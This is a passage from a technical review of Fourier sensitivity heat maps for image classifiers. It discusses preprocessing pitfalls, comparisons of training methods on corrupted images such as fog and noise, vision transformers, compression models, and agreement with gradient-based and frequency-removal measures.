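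*Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split using derivatives instead of added waves. Higher frequencies affected the output more for CIFAR-10, but not for ImageNet or TinyImageNet. Removing low frequencies during training lowered accuracy by only about 2% on CIFAR-10, but by more on the other two. TinyImageNet behaved like ImageNet even though its images are ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, much closer to the size of CIFAR-10 images. This suggests that image size is not the whole explanation. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), which studied input gradients, also found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset.

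Models tested on the same images can have been trained on different data. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) compares three models on 1,000 ImageNet images. A ResNet50V2 made more errors at high frequencies, while a vision transformer and BiT, a large convolutional network, were robust over most of the map. Both robust models had been pre-trained on a larger dataset, so the maps cannot separate the effects of architecture and training data.

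### Where in the pipeline to add the wave

Adding the wave at different points in the preprocessing produces different maps. A typical ImageNet program shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224 pixels and standardises the values by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before passing the image to the network.

Adding the wave before the crop changes both its frequency and its norm. A wave with 20 cycles across 256 pixels has 17.5 cycles in the crop, and because that is not a whole number, its energy spreads over several cells. The crop also reduces the norm by an eighth. Adding the wave before the photograph is resized can cause larger errors. A 256-pixel grid can represent at most 128 cycles, so it cannot represent a wave that has 200 cycles across a 500-pixel image. A program that smooths the image while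 shrinking it removes most of the wave, and one that only samples pixels turns it into a wave of 56 cycles.

Some researchers enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels to use a network built for ImageNet. A wave added before the enlargement can have at most 16 cycles per image, while one added afterwards can have up to 112.

Adding the wave after standardisation changes its size on the original pixels. ImageNet channels have standard deviations of about 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a wave of norm 15.7 added to standardised values has a norm of only 3.5 on the original pixels, and its amplitude drops from 25 file steps to about 6. Tsuzuku and Sato standardised the CIFAR images, subtracted channel means from ImageNet images and only rescaled the other datasets to run from 0 to 1. Their algorithm clips the perturbed image to the 0-to-1 range, so they evidently added the wave before standardisation,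 and the differences in preprocessing do not affect its size in pixel units.

The safest order is to resize and crop the image, add the wave, clip the pixel values, and then standardise. The result should go straight to the network, because saving it as a JPEG would remove some of the fine stripes.

Vision transformers add another size to consider, the patch size. A ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide, and applies the same weights to every patch. This is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, so Tsuzuku and Sato's proof about layers that skip pixels applies. Two waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of 14 cycles per image vary in the same way from patch to patch. For example, a wave with 14 cycles across the image looks identical in every patch of a row, as a flat shade does. The network can still distinguish these waves by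 the pattern inside each patch.

With 224-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, a transformer's map could have lines or spots at multiples of 14 cycles, caused by the patch grid rather than the photographs. Those at 14 and 28 cycles would fall inside the usual 63 × 63 window. With patches of 14 or 32 pixels, the spacing would be 16 or 7 cycles. No published study appears to have looked for these patterns.

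### High-resolution and non-photographic images

Recent heat maps still mostly cover standard photographs. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mapped two versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, on 500 pictures from ImageNet-100. Its faster training method lowered the error rate near the centre of the map but raised it in the "mid-to-high" range. The description of the map omits the norm and the window, so "mid-to-high" could mean 20 cycles per image or 80.

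Computing time is one obstacle at higher resolutions, because a 512 × 512 image has 131,074 distinct waves, about five times as many as a 224 × 224 image, and each classification is slower. For scientific images, the closest recent evidence comes from removing frequencies instead of adding them.

In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) imaged the same prostate tissue in infrared and, after staining, in ordinary colour. They trained a ResNet-50 to find tumours in each kind of image, then removed one band of frequencies at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. For the stained images, 51% of the total response came from frequencies above 56 cycles per image. For the infrared images, over 70% came from frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. The tissue, labels, architecture and image size were all the same, so the difference must come from the kind of image,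 including the infrared images having ten channels instead of three.

These shares are not directly comparable with the cells of a heat map, because the frequency bands contain very different numbers of cells. On a 256 × 256 grid, more than 80% of the cells lie above 56 cycles, so a 51% share there is modest per cell. Fewer than 0.1% of the cells lie below 3.5 cycles. Oh and colleagues also standardised their images to a standard deviation of about 1, which leaves no natural range for clipping. On these images, a wave would need a norm of about 80, instead of the usual 15.7, to be as strong relative to the data as it is on ImageNet.

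Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that the same pictures gave a different frequency profile at each image size. They removed one frequency component at a time from test images and recorded the loss of accuracy. For pictures of terrain, the lowest component accounted for 28% of the accuracy at 224 pixels, 41% at 112 and 47% at 56. For pictures of stained bowel tissue, the shares at those sizes were 24%, 33% and 35%.

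The two results for stained tissue may be compatible. Şirin and colleagues found that the lowest component was dominant, but that component is the average colour of the image, a single cell at the centre of a heat map. Oh and colleagues found that high frequencies were dominant, but the lowest band they removed was centred on 1.75 cycles per image and probably left the average colour intact.

### Settings that must match

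Before comparing two maps, a reader should check that everything matches except the one thing under study. A difference in any of these settings requires a new map:

- the training data, including pre-training, and the set of classes
- the test images and their number
- the image size at the network's input and, for transformers, the patch size
- the point at which the wave enters the pipeline, and the pixel scale there
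- the type and value of the norm, whether it applies per channel, and whether the program clips the result
- the phase and colour of the wave
- the score, unless the raw predictions are available to recalculate it

A few other differences can be corrected afterwards:

- the window, by cropping both maps to the range they share
- the unit of frequency, if the image sizes are known
- the position of zero frequency, at the centre or in the corners
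- the colour scale, if the underlying numbers are available
- the clean error, by subtracting it from each cell of an error-rate map

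## Comparing models and predicting the effect of image corruptions

When all the settings match, any difference between two maps beyond sampling error comes from the networks. Yin and colleagues used such comparisons to explain why training with noise makes a network better at classifying noisy and blurred images but worse at classifying foggy ones. Their explanation holds up well for noise, but one of their experiments with fog contradicts it.

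### The 2019 comparison

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network, in three ways: naturally, with Gaussian augmentation and with adversarial training. On ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 and replaced adversarial training with AutoAugment, a learned set of rules for transforming training images. Its developers had tuned these rules for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes because the corruption benchmark tests both.

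| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 |
| Perturbation norm | 4 | 15.7 |
| Test images | 1,000 | whole validation set |
| Cells shown | all | central 63 × 63 |
| Strongest noise in Gaussian augmentation (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With natural training, the CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both made it much more robust at high frequencies but shrank the patch of low error at the centre of the map. Gaussian augmentation had the same two effects on ImageNet. AutoAugment gave the largest area of low error around the centre, so within the window it was the most robust of the three at low and middle frequencies.

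Some of the shrinkage of the blue area on CIFAR-10 may come from differences in error on clean images, which was 3.7% for natural training, 6.3% for Gaussian augmentation and 12.8% for adversarial training. If blue stood for error rates below 10%, the adversarially trained network would have almost no blue cells even if the waves had no effect on it. Yin and colleagues call the low-frequency weakness "subtle" and do not subtract the clean error. On ImageNet the clean errors were much closer together (23.8% for natural training, 25.8% for Gaussian augmentation and 22.8% for AutoAugment), so the loss at low frequencies there is harder to attribute to clean error.

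### From single waves to whole bands

If training with noise makes a network rely more on low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues proposed, it should also make the network more robust to corruptions that mainly change high frequencies and less robust to those that mainly change low ones.

To test this, they added noise restricted to a band of frequencies. For each colour channel, they drew random pixel noise, kept only the frequencies in a square around either the lowest or the highest frequency, and scaled the result to a norm of 8. At high frequencies, the network trained with noise and the one trained with adversarial examples both did far better than the naturally trained one. With a low-frequency square three cells wide, which contains only flat shades and waves of at most one cycle in each direction, the naturally trained network had less than half the error rate of either other network.

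That last result is stronger evidence of a special weakness to low-frequency noise with Gaussian augmentation than with adversarial training. On clean images, the naturally trained network's error rate is already less than a third of the adversarially trained network's, so a ratio below one half under noise could arise without any special weakness. The naturally trained network's clean error rate is 59% of the rate with Gaussian augmentation, so the noise must have widened that gap. The noise harmed the adversarially trained network more than the naturally trained one only if the naturally trained network's error rate rose above about 9%. That is likely, because noise this strong typically changes a pixel by a quarter of the full range.

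Yin and colleagues also trained networks with a filter in front to make them prefer certain frequencies. The low-pass filter for CIFAR-10 kept 225 of the spectrum's 1,024 cells, those with at most seven cycles in each direction. By their definition, the high-pass filter removed far fewer cells, only the central row and column, which hold the flat shades and the exactly horizontal or vertical stripes. This makes the average of every row and column of pixels zero, so the filter still removes most slow shading.

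### Results on corrupted images

The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five levels of severity, mostly fits the explanation:

| Test images | Natural | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 54% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 47% | 76% |
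| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 62% | 71% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 86% | 72% | 85% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 78% | 95% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 88% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 68% | 86% |

Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on shot noise (the grain of a picture taken in poor light) by 24 percentage points and lowered it on fog by 18. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than three points, so a general loss of accuracy explains little of the drop on fog. The evidence for a specific weakness is less strong for adversarial training. It lost 17 points on fog, but it also lost about nine on clean images, and its excess error on low-contrast images was smaller than that of natural training.

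The ImageNet results for the filters fit the explanation even better. The high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on low contrast from 44% to 49%, but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%. The low-pass filter lowered accuracy to 40% on fog and 35% on low contrast, but raised it to 49% on Gaussian noise.

To summarise the pattern across all corruptions, Yin and colleagues calculated what share of each corruption's energy lies at high frequencies:

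share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Here C(X) is the corrupted image and H is a filter that keeps the 27 × 27 cells around the highest frequency. Pure pixel noise has a share of about 0.71, because those cells make up 71% of the grid. Even the finest vertical stripes count as low-frequency in this formula, because they don't vary from top to bottom and so lie outside the square.

They then plotted this share against each network's change in accuracy relative to natural training, and fitted a straight line. The lines for Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter rise, so these networks gain most on high-frequency corruptions. The network with the high-pass filter loses the most accuracy on those corruptions. The slope is better evidence than the centre of the heat map, because a loss of clean accuracy that affects all corruptions equally lowers the whole line without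 changing its slope. But each line is fitted to only 15 points, eight of which are kinds of noise or blur, and the low-frequency end depends mainly on fog, contrast and brightness.

AutoAugment does not fit a simple trade-off between high and low frequencies. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, although Yin and colleagues note that its heat map is worse than the naturally trained network's at some frequencies. Its lead is even larger by mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by the naturally trained network's error and averages the ratios. Natural training scores 100 on this measure, AutoAugment 64, Gaussian augmentation 98 and adversarial training 108. Adversarial training does worse than natural training despite its higher average accuracy, because ratios give more weight to corruptions on which the naturally trained network has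 low error. On brightness, for example, the adversarially trained network's error is two and a half times the naturally trained network's.

### The fog-noise experiment

If sensitivity to low frequencies is what makes fog harmful, training on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", a random sum of waves in which each frequency has the strength it typically has in the fog corruption:

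fog noise = Σ z(i,j) · U(i,j)

Each z(i,j) is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ(i,j), which they set from fog's average spectrum. A network trained on images with this noise did become more robust to low-frequency waves, as its heat map shows. But its accuracy on actual fog fell at every level of severity:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
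|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Fog-noise training | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

A general loss of accuracy can't explain this, because the gap grows from 5 points in light fog to 28 in dense fog. The map improved at the very frequencies where fog has most of its energy, yet the network got worse at recognising objects in fog. Someone choosing between these two networks by the centre of their maps would have picked the one that does worse in fog.

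Yin and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is an asymmetry in natural images. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but it can't ignore low ones. They point out that accuracy falls much faster when a filter removes low frequencies than when it removes high ones. This is a plausible reason why low-frequency training is difficult, though it doesn't explain why the network improved on low-frequency waves but not on fog.

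### What an average spectrum leaves out

Part of the answer is that fog and fog noise are alike only in their average spectrum. The linear classifier from earlier sections shows why this is not enough. Any change to an image is a sum of waves, Σ z_k · U_k, where k runs over all frequencies, with two phases for each. It changes the classifier's score by Σ z_k · ⟨w,U_k⟩. If the coefficients z_k are independent of each other and average zero, the mean squared change in the score is

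Σ σ_k² · ⟨w,U_k⟩²

The spectrum supplies the strengths σ_k and the heat map reflects the responses ⟨w,U_k⟩. For noise of this kind, the two together therefore determine how strongly the corruption acts on the score. For other corruptions the formula has a term for every pair of waves:

Σ_k Σ_l E[z_k · z_l] · ⟨w,U_k⟩ · ⟨w,U_l⟩

where E means the average over images. The average spectrum describes only the terms with k = l. Suppose a classifier has responses of 1 and −1 to two waves, and a corruption adds both with coefficients of size 1. If their signs are independent, the typical change in the score is 1.41. If the signs always agree, the two effects cancel and the change is 0, and if they always differ it is 2. All three corruptions have the same average spectrum. In a real picture, such relations between waves are what makes an edge or a bank of fog look different from random noise.

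The spectrum also leaves out how a corruption depends on the image. Halving a picture's contrast halves each pixel's difference from the average brightness. If a linear classifier has b = 0 and doesn't respond to flat shades, its score also halves but keeps its sign, so the loss of contrast causes no errors. Noise with the same average spectrum is unrelated to the picture and can change the score's sign. Fog also lowers contrast and usually lightens a picture, while fog noise darkens pictures as often as it lightens them. A network can therefore learn to handle fog noise without learning anything useful about fog.

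Whether fog looks like a low-frequency corruption depends on how its spectrum is plotted. Şirin and colleagues recalculated the spectra of fog and two other corruptions with the method used in 2019, but plotted them on a logarithmic scale because fog's higher-frequency part would be invisible on the original scale.

Another 2019 experiment also suggests that fog is a special case. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the corruptions they could apply to training images except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy reached 93% when they left out shot noise, and rose from 82% to 90% when they left out contrast. When they left out fog, accuracy was 90.6%, barely above the 90.0% of natural training, even though the training images included changes in both contrast and brightness. Training with AutoAugment gave 95% accuracy on fog without using fog images or imitating fog's spectrum.

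### Maps of vision transformers

Later comparisons between architectures have similar limits. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* lists percentiles for its three ImageNet maps. The median cell was 40.4% for a ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for the transformer ViT L-16. The paper calls these error rates, but the transformer's clean error is about 15%, and adding a wave is very unlikely to halve a network's errors, so the percentiles must come from some other score. A fool ratio, which is zero when no wave is added, would produce such values.

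The heat map suggests that the transformer is more robust than BiT at almost every frequency, and it did better on most corruptions. At the highest severity, its accuracy on fog was 48%, compared with 27% for a BiT model with a similar number of parameters. On low contrast, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 17% for the BiT model, and several smaller transformers did worse than all the BiT networks. Fog and loss of contrast both mainly affect low frequencies, so the heat map can't explain why the transformer architecture had a clear advantage on fog but not on low contrast.

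In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, a training method called HAT made ViT-B less sensitive to added waves, especially in the outer part of the window. It also raised clean accuracy from 82.0% to as much as 83.2%. The paper compares error rates without subtracting the clean error, so about one percentage point of the improvement may come from higher clean accuracy instead of lower sensitivity to the waves.

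FastDINOv2, from Zhang and colleagues, is a more puzzling case. The method trains a transformer on shrunken images for the first three quarters of training, then on full-size images with a patch of random noise. On ImageNet-100-C, the corrupted version of the test set, accuracy rose modestly on low-frequency corruptions, by 4.6 percentage points on contrast, 3.7 on frost and 0.8 on fog. It rose much more on noise, from 32% to 58% on Gaussian noise and from 27% to 55% on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

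A reader would expect the opposite from the map, because it shows higher error in the "mid-to-high" range and random pixel noise has most of its energy at high frequencies. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the map may cover only the usual 63 × 63 window, which contains 8% of the energy of pixel noise in a 224-pixel image. Zhang and colleagues also mention lower error in the "high" band, but they don't define the bands. They call the effect of training on shrunken images a high-frequency bias in the text and a low-frequency bias in a table caption. When comparing models, "fewer errors when low-frequency waves are added" is clearer than "bias".

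The improvement also depended on the scale of training. With a larger transformer trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the average error on corrupted images was 56.7% for the new method and 56.5% for the standard one, so the main benefit at that scale was that training took less compute.

### Reducing a map to one or two numbers

An average over many cells makes it possible to rank networks. The 2026 paper *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* does this for networks that have lost 90% of their weights, using the average relative rise in error over the map. Its ranking can be set beside accuracy on CIFAR-10-C:

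| Pruning method | Rise in error, low band | Rise in error, high band | Rise in error, whole map | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 96.1% | 77.7% |
| Hessian-Aware Pruning | 10.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 95.8% | 75.9% |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 9.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 93.6% | 75.5% |
| AdaSAP | 12.5% | 15.3% | 14.7% | 89.6% | 67.7% |

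The average over the heat map ranks the methods in the same order as the corruption benchmark. Clean accuracy also gives that order and takes far less work to measure. The best evidence for the map comes from the two methods in the middle of the ranking. Their clean accuracies differ by 2.1 points, but their map averages are almost equal and their corruption accuracies differ by 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Four networks are too few to show whether this pattern holds in general. The paper also measures corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100, with similar results, but has no heat maps for that dataset.

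Which method looks more robust can also depend on the dataset, even when the waves and the score are the same. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports accuracy averaged over all waves, with 1,024 images per wave. At norm 4, one of its training penalties raised this average on CIFAR-10 from 31.5% to 48.7%, although clean accuracy fell by seven points. On SVHN, the same penalty left clean accuracy at 96.4% but lowered the average from 77.4% to 71.1%.

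### Maps for image compression

The method also works for programs that don't classify anything. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, compared standard formats such as JPEG2000 with neural networks that learn to compress images. They added a single wave to each picture, compressed and restored it, and measured the result by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1, this is

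PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared pixel difference)

A higher PSNR means a closer match. Each program has two maps. One compares the restored picture with the perturbed picture to measure how faithfully the program copies its input. The other compares the restored picture with the original to measure how well the program removes the wave. These aims conflict. A program that copied its input perfectly would score infinity on the copying map but only 10 · log₁₀(d1·d2/v²) on the removal map, because the wave would still be there in full.

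All the programs copied low and middle frequencies better than high ones. The neural networks were better at removing high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones, while JPEG2000 removed waves poorly at every frequency. Lieberman and colleagues explain the networks' behaviour with a simplified linear model. When trained on natural images, a linear compressor that stores r numbers for an image with K colour channels keeps roughly the waves with i² + j² ≤ r/(πK) and deletes the rest. It does this because low frequencies account for most of the variation between photographs.

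Here too, the map predicted classification accuracy poorly. Lieberman and colleagues compressed corrupted ImageNet pictures before giving them to a ResNet-50. Pruned compression networks, and one trained for a different measure of visual similarity, improved its accuracy on high-frequency corruptions more than the standard networks did, yet they looked worse in the removal map. Lieberman and colleagues attribute this apparent contradiction to the score, PSNR. Each cell shows the average error over the whole picture, not the frequencies where that error lies. A compressor can lower its PSNR by deleting fine detail that the classifier doesn't need.

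### Does frequency bias predict robustness?

Comparing a few networks can't settle whether frequency preferences explain robustness in general. The largest test so far, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), evaluated 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, including with data augmentation, adversarial training and self-supervised methods. Gavrikov and Keuper removed either high or low frequencies from the test images, instead of using heat maps, and divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its clean accuracy. They averaged these ratios over filters that keep 10% to 40% of the spectrum to calculate a low-frequency and a high-frequency bias for each network.

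Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias correlated with robustness to adversarial attacks, but not meaningfully with accuracy on corrupted and unusually difficult images. High-frequency bias, which many researchers had regarded as a defect, correlated with better results on every kind of test except adversarial attacks. But that benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point, and even the network with the strongest bias recognised only 9% of the high-frequency images on average.

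Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on corrupted images fell as low-frequency bias rose, while the other networks showed a moderate correlation with a lot of scatter. A study of only one group could therefore have reached a conclusion that did not hold for the other. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains generalisation, even with a fixed architecture. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) still cited their study as evidence that several assumptions about bias and robustness do not hold.

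The result is compatible with Yin and colleagues' claim that a frequency preference helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged accuracy over many corruptions, so a gain of 24 points on shot noise and a loss of 18 on fog would nearly cancel out. Correlating the biases with each corruption separately would test the 2019 claim more directly. Gavrikov and Keuper's result is still evidence against using a frequency preference as an overall measure of robustness.

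Deliberately changing a network's frequency sensitivity gives better evidence of cause and effect than correlations do. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) controlled the balance of high and low frequencies in a network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the pixels. This changed the network's robustness to both corruptions and adversarial attacks. Vaish and colleagues trained networks on images with added waves, which improved average accuracy on corrupted images with almost no loss on clean ones. On ImageNet, their method was 4.1 points more accurate on corrupted images than AugMax, a method that takes more computation and searches for difficult combinations of image changes. Their waves covered the whole spectrum, whereas fog noise is concentrated at low frequencies, which may partly explain why training with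 their waves helped and training with fog noise did harm.

Two networks can have heat maps with the same general pattern but very different robustness to adversarial attacks. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) made heat maps on four datasets for three kinds of ResNet-18: one trained naturally, one trained adversarially, and one trained only on images without high frequencies. The last two were both sensitive mainly to low-frequency waves. But under a 20-step adversarial attack on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 52%, while the one trained on filtered images fell to 0.05%.

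### What a comparison of maps supports

If two networks' maps are made with the same settings, comparing them shows which network makes more errors at each frequency, for waves of the tested size. To attribute the difference to the training method, a researcher also needs several training runs per method and a correction for each network's error on uncorrupted images.

Predictions are most reliable for random noise whose waves are independent of each other and of the image. A network with lower error than another at all the frequencies where such noise has energy, tested at a comparable strength, will probably handle the noise better. For blur, the map gives a reasonable first guess that mostly matches the 2019 results, but it is less reliable because blur removes parts of the image and adds nothing. Gaussian augmentation, for example, improved accuracy on glass blur by 24 points but lowered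 it on motion blur by almost four. For fog and contrast, the map can suggest an explanation but can't replace a test on foggy or low-contrast images.

Testing a model directly on corrupted images seldom takes more computation than making a heat map. All 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at five severities require 750,000 classifications, about one and a half times as many as a map with 1,000 images and a seventh as many as one with the whole test set. If the relevant corruptions are known and can be generated by a program, it makes sense to measure accuracy on them first and then use the map to look for reasons. Lieberman and colleagues recommend heat maps for cases where no corrupted images are available.

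## Checking the map against other frequency measurements

Each cell of a heat map gives a classifier's average response to one added wave. Researchers have also measured frequency sensitivity by differentiating the loss, removing frequencies from images, searching for the smallest harmful change, and using tests from human vision research. These methods measure different things, so two correct measurements of the same network can give different results.

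### The Fourier transform of the input gradient

The input gradient g holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, so adding a small perturbation δ to the image changes the loss by about ⟨g,δ⟩. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo) uses this gradient to compute a sensitivity for each frequency.

Let c be the list of an image's Fourier coefficients and A the inverse Fourier transform, which turns coefficients into pixels, so that X = A·c. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is

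gradient with respect to c = A* · g

where A* is the adjoint of A (its transpose, with every complex entry conjugated). If the transform is unitary, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector, A* equals A⁻¹, which is the forward Fourier transform. Applying that transform to the pixel gradient therefore gives the derivative with respect to every frequency at once, without running the network again. A transform that puts a factor of 1/N² on one side only is not unitary, but it makes every coefficient wrong by the same factor, so relative values survive. With waves that are not orthogonal, the errors would differ between frequencies.

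The response formula for a linear classifier also holds for very small waves, with g in place of the weights. Averaging the squared response over all phases gives

mean of ⟨g,U(i,j)⟩² = |ĝ(i,j)|²

where ĝ is the unitary Fourier transform of g. The right-hand side is the gradient's power at that frequency, P(i,j). It equals the mean squared change in loss, divided by v², from a tiny wave of random phase. The gradient method is thus close to a loss-based heat map in which v is almost zero.

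It also takes much less computation. Krishnamachari and colleagues used 1,000 images, which took 1,000 forward passes through the network and 1,000 backward passes to calculate the derivatives. A CIFAR-10 heat map with the same images would take 514,000 forward passes.

### What the summary of the gradient leaves out

To get a simple curve, Krishnamachari and colleagues group the frequencies into rings by their distance from the centre, rounded to the nearest whole number. For each ring k they calculate its share of the total power, leaving out zero frequency:

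P_k = (sum of P(i,j) over ring k) / (sum of P(i,j) over all rings)

They then average these shares over the images. Dividing by the total removes the overall strength of the response, as two hypothetical networks show:

| Frequencies | Network A, power | Network A, share | Network B, power | Network B, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 10% | 1 | 50% |
| Middle | 4 | 20% | 0.6 | 30% |
| High | 14 | 70% | 0.4 | 20% |

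Network B responds less in every band, yet its curve peaks at low frequencies, which could be mistaken for evidence of a low-frequency weakness. The curves of adversarially trained networks also peak at low frequencies on every dataset in the study, but the curves alone don't show that these networks are more sensitive there than naturally trained ones.

Normalising each image separately also gives all images equal weight. Without normalisation, a few uncertain images would dominate the average. In a two-class problem, the loss gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the network's scores respond equally in both cases, an image with p = 0.6 has a gradient 40 times as large as one with p = 0.99. Equal weighting, however, means that images no reasonable wave could push into another class count as much as those near the decision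 boundary. A heat map's error rate depends heavily on how close images are to that boundary, so the two measurements weight images differently.

On a 32 × 32 grid, ring 1 has 8 cells and ring 15 has 84, so a network that was equally sensitive at every cell would appear about ten times as sensitive in ring 15 as in ring 1. Dividing each ring's power by its number of cells would make the curve easier to compare with a heat map. The rings also discard direction, so they can't show whether a network responds more to vertical stripes than to slanted ones.

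Krishnamachari and colleagues also lose colour information, because they average the gradient over the three channels before transforming it. If the gradient at some frequency is +1 in red, −1 in green and 0 in blue, the average is zero, although red–green stripes at that frequency would change the loss. Averaging first corresponds to a map made with grey waves, which are the same in every channel. Transforming each channel separately and then adding the powers would correspond to a map made with waves whose signs are chosen independently in each channel.

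### Agreement with heat maps

Krishnamachari and colleagues also made heat maps with waves of norm 4. On CIFAR-10, the naturally trained network made the most errors at medium to high frequencies, and its gradient had the most power at high frequencies. On SVHN, errors were most common at low to medium frequencies, and the gradient peaked at low frequencies. They judged the agreement by eye and did not report a correlation coefficient, so the comparison supports agreement on the broad region of sensitivity but not on individual cells.

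A better test is to change the gradient deliberately and see whether the map follows. Krishnamachari and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss. To push a network towards low frequencies, for example, they trained it on

loss = usual loss + λ · (sum of P_k over rings with k > N/6)

with λ = 0.5. Other penalties favoured middle frequencies, high frequencies or an even spread. On both datasets, the heat maps changed as intended. The network pushed towards low frequencies made most errors with low-frequency waves, the one pushed towards the middle made most errors there, and the one with an even spread was sensitive across the spectrum. The published comparison does not include the network pushed towards high frequencies.

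The gradient shares do not predict how many errors the waves cause overall, because the shares always add up to one:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, mean accuracy with waves | SVHN, clean accuracy | SVHN, mean accuracy with waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9% | 31.5% | 96.4% | 77.4% |
| Pushed towards low frequencies | 87.1% | 47.5% | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Pushed towards middle frequencies | 90.6% | 54.3% | 93.1% | 70.9% |

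Pushing a network towards middle frequencies helped on CIFAR-10 but did harm on SVHN. The penalty described in the previous section, which favours an even spread, also did harm on SVHN.

On ImageNet, naturally trained networks responded to a wide range of frequencies, most strongly to those in the middle. This supports Tsuzuku and Sato's finding of a weak spot at middle frequencies. However, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer was more sensitive to middle and high ones.

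The gradient and the heat map can disagree when a network responds only to changes above a certain size. Suppose part of a network outputs max(0, a − 1), where a is its response to a wave. At a = 0 the derivative is zero, so the gradient shows no sensitivity. A wave large enough to make a equal 3 raises the output to 2, and that wave's cell in the heat map could be bright.

### Removing frequencies instead of adding them

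A network can respond strongly to a frequency that photographs hardly contain. It can also depend on a frequency at which an extra wave does little harm. A linear classifier shows the difference. Adding a wave changes its score by v · ⟨w,U⟩ in one direction or the other. Removing the image's own component at that frequency, X_f, changes the score by −⟨w,X_f⟩, which depends on how strong the component was. If X_f has the same phase as the test wave, typical numbers might be:

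| | Response to a wave of norm 1 | Norm of the image's own component | Change from adding a wave of norm 4 | Change from removing the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Fast wave | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

The heat map would have a dark cell for the slow wave and a bright one for the fast wave, but in a removal test the slow wave would matter ten times as much as the fast one. The results differ because the map measures sensitivity to added energy, while removal measures reliance on content already in the image.

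*Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello, Hirata and Wang, 2021) defines the importance of a frequency as the accuracy a network loses when a filter sets that frequency's coefficient to zero. The filter also has to remove the mirrored coefficient. A single frequency may have too small an effect to measure, so the experiments remove whole bands of equal energy, five on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and ten on ImageNet and VGGFace2, a dataset of faces. They never remove the zero frequency.

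The third and fourth of the five bands mattered most on CIFAR-10, and the second and third on SVHN. Lower frequencies tended to matter more on the two datasets with larger images. The pattern varied much more between datasets than between the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet architectures, and Abello and colleagues suggest that the bias may come more from the data than from the networks.

Abello and colleagues also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared pixel change from the removal. This ratio was highest for middle or higher bands on every dataset. It is affected by their definition of energy, which uses the magnitude of each coefficient, not its square. One wave of magnitude 10 therefore has the same "energy" as ten waves of magnitude 1, but removing the single wave causes ten times the squared pixel change. High bands contain many weak waves, so removing them causes less distortion,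 which raises the ratio.

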